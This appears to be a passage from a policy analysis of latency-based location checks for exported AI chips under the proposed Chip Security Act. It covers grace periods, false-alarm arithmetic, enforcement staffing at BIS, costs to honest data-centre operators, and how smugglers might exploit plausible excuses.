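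4. **12:00 on Wednesday, query to the operator.** If the retries at 04:00 and 12:00 have also failed, the verifier contacts the operator with the chips' identities, the times of the failures and the date of the last pass. It asks for the cause and a repair date. Meanwhile it can look for a changed route and ask internet providers about faults.
5. **From Wednesday, grace period.** An operator who gives no explanation has three days. One who gives a reason that the verifier can confirm, such as a power cut that the electricity company acknowledges, has until the repair date, up to a limit of 14 days. A pass at any point closes the case.
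6. **Alarm.** If the grace period ends without a pass, the verifier sends one alarm for the site to a person, along with the results of the earlier steps.

The verifier should wait longer before raising an alarm over a slow chip than a silent one, because a reply to Osaka in 12 ms still rules out Shanghai. It could reasonably allow the slow chip a month, as long as the chip keeps answering at that speed. Silence doesn't rule out Shanghai, and a silent chip may have been smuggled out soon after its last successful check. If that check was three weeks ago, a three-day grace period could mean the chip has been in Shanghai for more than three weeks before the alarm is raised. The verifier should therefore check the rest of the site on the first evening of silence.

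The rules also need to limit total grace time, because an operator could otherwise report a new fault every time a grace period was about to end. For example, a site might get 30 days of grace a year, after which any further silence would lead to an inspection.

In the example with 200 sites, the 15 five-day outages a year would cause no alarms if every operator gave a reason the verifier could confirm. A month-long cable repair would still cause one. If somebody moved a whole cluster and ignored the verifier's query, the alarm would come about four days after the chips stopped responding. A smuggler with a convincing story about a power cut could delay the alarm until about day 15. At 44 chips a day, the smugglers in the Indian case would have moved about 650 by then.

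## What false alarms cost customers and enforcement agencies

Most alarms from a location check will probably be false, even if the check rarely goes wrong, because honest sites greatly outnumber dishonest ones. Take 1,000 sites, and suppose that ten operators have moved their chips to a forbidden country. The system raises an alarm about nine of the ten. Over the same year it also raises an alarm about 2% of the 990 honest sites:

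false alarms = 990 × 2% ≈ 20

all alarms = 9 + 20 = 29

share that are false = 20 / 29 ≈ 69%

If 10% of honest sites have an alarm in a year, 99 of the 108 alarms are false, or 92%.

Both rates are assumptions, but neither is far-fetched. In the earlier example with 200 sites, a rule that gave operators no time to explain produced 15 false alarms a year, or 7.5 per 100 sites. Retries and grace periods could plausibly reduce that to 2 or fewer per 100 sites, unless many of the sites depended on a cable that broke.

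An alarm is useful even if most alarms are false. Before an alarm, the chance that a given site has moved its chips is one in 100. After one, the chance rises to about one in three at the lower false-alarm rate, or one in 12 at the higher rate. If a site has no alarms during the year, the chance falls to about one in 1,000.

The share of false alarms also depends on how common diversion is:

| Diverted sites out of 1,000 | False alarms, 2% of honest sites | False alarms, 10% of honest sites |
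|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 21 (96%) | 100 of 101 (99%) |
| 10 | 20 of 29 (69%) | 99 of 108 (92%) |
| 50 | 19 of 64 (30%) | 95 of 140 (68%) |

It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The range is wide because researchers must work from detected cases.

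Most of the 450,000 smuggled chips would never have responded to a check from a declared site, because smuggling typically happens in transit. So although those chips would fill 900 sites at 500 chips per site, that doesn't mean ten diverted sites in 1,000 is far too few. Ten may even be too many for clusters that an operator installs, connects and later moves.

The share of alarms that are false would also rise if the checks deterred smugglers. If nine of the ten dishonest operators gave up, the share at the lower rate would go from 69% to 96%, with no change in the check's accuracy. An agency that judged the system by how many alarms led to a smuggler might therefore abandon a system that was deterring smuggling.

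American police have a similar problem with burglar alarms. Typically, more than nine in ten of the alarm calls they attend are false. Many cities fine owners for repeated false alarms, and some police forces wait for a camera or a witness to confirm a break-in before they send anyone. For chips, a measurement from a second landmark can play the camera's role, and it costs almost nothing compared with a visit.

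### How many alarms BIS could investigate

BIS already has other sources of leads. Tavenner lists trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks, which are visits abroad to confirm that the declared buyer has the goods. Location alarms would add work at an agency that Avellar and Grunewald describe as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. They report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but think even that would not fully close the gap.

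The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects BIS to need ten more full-time staff and $12 million over 2026–2031 to carry out the Chip Security Act. That is about $2 million a year, or less than 0.5% of the requested budget.

How far ten people would go depends on the time each alarm takes. A reasonable guess is ten hours to read the record, question the operator and ask internet providers about faults. If that doesn't settle the matter, two people visit the site. With travel and a written report, the visit takes each of them about four working days, or 64 hours together. If half of all alarms lead to a visit:

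average time per alarm = 10 + 0.5 × 64 = 42 hours

The 29 alarms in the first example would then take about 1,200 hours a year, or two-thirds of one person's working time. The 108 alarms in the second would take about 4,500 hours, or the working time of two and a half people. False alarms account for 840 of the hours in the first example and nearly 4,200 in the second.

Some of the ten new staff would have to write rules and report to Congress. If the equivalent of five of them worked on alarms, they could handle about 210 a year. That would cover roughly 7,400 sites at the 2% rate, but only 2,000 at the 10% rate. The staff the budget office expects could therefore be enough or too few, depending on how well the system is designed.

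Counting alarms by chip rather than by site would overwhelm officials much sooner. In the earlier example with 200 sites, spending just one hour on each of the 7,300 chip alarms would occupy four people full time. The 15 site alarms would take 630 hours, including visits.

Visits are harder to expand than desk work because BIS needs people who can reach the site quickly and know what a data centre should look like. A visit to an honest site also takes an inspector away from other cases, such as a shipment of chips that has never connected. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections too labour-intensive for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports.

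### What an alarm costs an honest customer

The direct costs of a false alarm are small. An operator might spend 40 hours finding the fault, collecting records and answering questions, and another 24 hosting the inspectors. At $100 an hour, these 64 hours cost $6,400, which is less than the price of one chip.

A delayed order can cost far more. Suppose that an alarm holds up the export licence for 1,000 new chips by 30 days, and that each chip would have earned $3 an hour in rent:

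lost income = 1,000 × 24 × 30 × $3 ≈ $2.2 million

This is more than 300 times the cost of the staff time. The November 2026 licence rule increases the risk, because BIS can now hold up an order to Malaysia or Singapore by not deciding on the licence.

If every false alarm caused such a delay, an honest site would lose on average about $43,000 a year at the 2% rate and $216,000 at the 10% rate. A site of 500 chips, rented out around the clock at the same price, would earn about $13 million a year, so the average loss would be 0.3% to 1.6% of its income. Many businesses could accept that average, but some sites would have more false alarms than others. A site on an island with one good cable might have one every year, while a site in Chicago might never have any.

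An alarm could also damage a customer's reputation, particularly given the political attention to chip smuggling in late 2026. On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and about sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. The chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said in his written evidence that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would continue to investigate (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

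A supplier that may have to defend its past sales in public has a good reason to drop any customer with an unexplained alarm. An honest customer could therefore lose its supplier before an inspector arrives. BIS and the chipmakers could limit this harm by keeping alarms confidential until an investigation ends and, if an alarm proves false, telling everyone who knew about it.

The cost would rise again if an alarm automatically slowed or stopped the chips, which Brass and Aarne's IAPS report treats as a later possibility. A false alarm that stopped 500 chips for three days would cost $108,000 in lost rent. Across the 1,000 sites, that would come to about $2.2 million a year at the 2% rate and $10.7 million at the 10% rate. The second figure is close to the highest published estimate of the cost of running a worldwide network of landmarks, so if false alarms were common, the interruptions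 could cost customers as much as the verifier spends on measuring.

The Congressional Budget Office also found that the Act would impose a duty on private companies, but at a cost below the legal threshold for a large mandate, roughly $200 million a year. That is reassuring for American exporters. The estimate is probably little help in judging costs to a data centre in Johor, because the threshold concerns costs to the private sector in the United States.

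Location checks may also benefit customers. A July 2025 draft of the Act, published by the House Rules Committee, argued that better security would allow more flexible export controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. If location checks made each licence 30 days faster, a customer with one order a year would gain more than it lost to false alarms, even at the 10% rate. But BIS would have discretion over how quickly it issued licences.

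### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Act had not become law by early December 2026, but it was close. Members of both houses introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it with no visible split on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while the House bill's legislative record shows a 42 to 0 vote.

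By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed for the final package, and Eastland reports that he gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Congress still had to publish and pass the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's prospects were good.

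The Act would not necessarily require timing checks, because the Commerce Department would choose among several mechanisms. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three kinds in the draft: facility inspections, company attestations, and location signals based on pings. The House Rules Committee draft would allow a company headquartered in the United States, or one of its subsidiaries, to provide the attestations.

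The choice between attestations, inspections and timing checks largely determines how many false alarms there would be. An attestation can't fail because of a congested network link, but it proves little if the company signing it is mistaken or dishonest. Inspectors rarely accuse an honest operator wrongly, but inspections cost more and happen less often. CSET's researchers recommend that BIS initially accept either inspections or timing checks. The operator of a site with a poor connection could then choose inspections and avoid most of the false alarms.

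The version the House committee passed would give the department up to a year to bring in the requirement. Rehman quotes it as requiring reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. Rehman thinks the deadline is much too long and wants the department to act well before it. Some of that time would be useful to honest operators, because BIS could run the checks for several months without consequences and count how often chips at inspected sites failed. Huizenga's text for the defence bill would also start an assessment of possible mechanisms on the day the Act became law. The assessment would include "robust consultation" of the public, through which operators could submit their own failure records.

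The reporting requirement is less settled. In response to fears of government surveillance, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This matches the 2025 drafts, but Huizenga's later wording could require a company to report any failure to confirm a chip's location if the company does not resolve the failure in time.

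In the example with 1,000 sites, few of the 20 or 99 false alarms would reach BIS under the 2025 wording, but most of them could under the later wording. The campaign's assurance is therefore accurate only if the final Act keeps the older duty or the department uses its discretion to similar effect.

Under the Act, a failed check probably won't stop a chip from working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a provision that rules out kill switches, which shut chips down remotely, and geofencing, which makes them work only in permitted places. If that provision is in the final text, a false alarm will expose customers to questions, inspections and delays, but they won't lose computing. A later law could change this. For example, Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, plans to propose a licence requirement.

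### What Nvidia has announced and what it has left open

Nvidia's requirement may affect customers before the Act does. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule, announced on 30 November, requires specialist cloud providers abroad to use Fleet Intelligence, whose location data will support BIS's audits.

Some of the data could help explain a failed check. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of an article in The Register, says the software records power consumption, temperature, hardware status, system configuration and network delay. A key in the chip signs this information before the software sends it to Nvidia. Suppose a chip's replies become 3 ms slower while its temperature and power use follow their normal daily pattern without a break. Nobody can have flown the chip elsewhere in that time, so the network is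 the likely cause. The data are less useful if the chip stops replying, because they stop at the same moment.

Nvidia has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. A provider therefore can't tell from the announcement how many checks its chips are allowed to fail, how long it has to repair a fault, whether Nvidia would inform BIS before asking for an explanation, or whether a failed check would delay its next delivery.

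In his written statement to the Senate committee, Huang mentioned Fleet Intelligence once, as a way to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", and did not discuss failed checks. At the hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The missing rules matter because Nvidia has conflicting incentives. It earns money from its customers, so it could excuse too many failures to avoid offending them. But it would look much worse for overlooking a real smuggler than for reporting an honest customer, especially after that hearing, so it could also report too many. Written rules on when to query a customer and when to notify BIS would protect honest providers from overcautious reporting and from favouritism towards their competitors. They would also help BIS interpret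 Nvidia's alarms.

### Who has to prove where the chips are

The main proposals put the burden of proof on companies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, recommended software that would let a chip's owner prove the chip was not in China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund likewise says on a campaign page that companies, not the government, would prove that their chips remain in authorised places.

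Requiring operators to prove where their chips are is sensible as long as the proof is easy to give. BIS can't search the world for a missing chip, while an operator with a good connection can clear itself with one fast reply. The requirement becomes unfair when a network fault prevents the operator from giving that proof. A data centre behind a broken cable, for example, can't reply fast enough even though its chips haven't moved. The rules should then accept other evidence, such as an inspection, and it would be fairer if the verifier paid for the inspection when the fault was in a landmark or a distant network.

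The proof required also depends on the consequence. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS investigate when there is reason to suspect a violation, and take enforcement action only if the investigation confirms one. A failed check would therefore justify an inquiry but not a fine. Customers have less protection against delays to licences and deliveries. BIS can delay a licence without first proving a violation, and a supplier needs no proof to move a customer to the back of the queue. A delayed order is probably the most serious harm from a false alarm, so honest operators could have the least chance to defend themselves against their largest loss. It would help to set a fixed time limit after which an unresolved alarm could no longer delay an order.

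### The dispute over false alarms

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the Act would burden responsible firms, which would spend their time reporting false positives. It also argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

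The critics are right that, at either rate, most alarms would concern honest operators, and a smuggler who never registers a site would cause none. The figures are weaker evidence that the burden would be heavy. An honest site would average one false alarm every 50 years at a 2% yearly risk, and one every ten years at 10%. Even if 99 operators had a false alarm in a given year, the other 891 would not. The complaint is strongest for sites that fail repeatedly for reasons outside their control, which need a closer landmark or a different method of verification.

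Doubts about feasibility have weakened since March. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the measures, although Newsroom America reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. But a company can know how to build a location check without knowing how often it will fail at honest sites, so the industry association's word "untested" is still fair in that narrower sense.

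Supporters reply that an alarm only tells investigators where to look. AI Frontiers presents location data as an early signal that would make BIS's enforcement more targeted, and Tavenner's interview with CSET's Jacob Feldgoise describes alarms as leads. The arithmetic supports this claim. To find nine of the ten diverted sites among 1,000, inspectors choosing at random would need about 900 visits. If they followed alarms, they would need 29 visits at a 2% false-alarm rate, or 108 at a 10% rate, which is still only about an eighth of the random total.

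Supporters are less convincing when they say that an alarm only directs investigators. That is true for BIS, but the customer may also face a delay, a worried supplier and a week of questions. The two sides are partly talking about different effects. Alarms save inspectors time even when most are false, but the false ones still burden people who did nothing wrong.

Supporters also rely on inspection, which is a real safeguard if there are enough inspectors and they are hard to fool. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* raises the danger that dummy servers could deceive inspectors. A deceived inspector would close a true alarm as a false one. If this happened to three of the nine true alarms in the first example, BIS's records would show 23 false alarms instead of 20, and officials might conclude that the check was less reliable than it was. Asking the chips on site to sign a fresh random number would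 prevent most of these errors.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether on-chip technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions, and whether they would preserve trust in American technology abroad. On these figures, the controls can't replace enforcement, because someone has to sort the nine true alarms from the 20 or 99 false ones. Trust will depend largely on how investigators treat the honest operators who are flagged.

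### How innocent failures give smugglers an excuse

False alarms can also cause missed diversions. Suppose that BIS can visit 20 sites a year and has no good way to tell which alarms are serious. With 29 alarms, it visits about two-thirds of the sites and finds six of the nine diverted clusters. With 108 alarms, 99 of them false, it visits fewer than one in five sites and finds only one or two of the diverted clusters, even though the check flagged all nine in both cases.

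If honest sites fail often, most of their explanations are true, and officials would naturally start accepting explanations without a visit. An official who has heard about 50 power cuts will probably believe the next one, so a smuggler can claim a power cut too. The excuse needs no technical skill, and it becomes more believable as more honest operators have the same problem.

A strict rule that accepts no excuses would close this gap, but only by sending BIS back to 108 sites with 20 visits. It is better to check the explanations with electricity companies, internet providers and neighbouring machines. Suppose that such checks clear 90% of the false alarms but also let through two in ten smugglers, because some time their move to coincide with a real fault:

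false alarms left = 99 × 10% ≈ 10

true alarms left = 9 × 80% ≈ 7

BIS could then visit all 17 remaining sites and find about seven diverted clusters. That is two fewer than the check originally flagged, but several times as many as BIS would find by picking 17 of the 108 alarms at random.

The percentages are guesses, and smugglers would adapt. They might choose a country where power cuts are frequent and records are poor, or bribe somebody to confirm their story. BIS should therefore visit, at random, a few of the sites whose explanations it has accepted. If it cleared 90 sites based on documents and visited nine of them without warning, a smuggler with a convincing excuse would still have a one in ten chance of having to show an inspector the chips.
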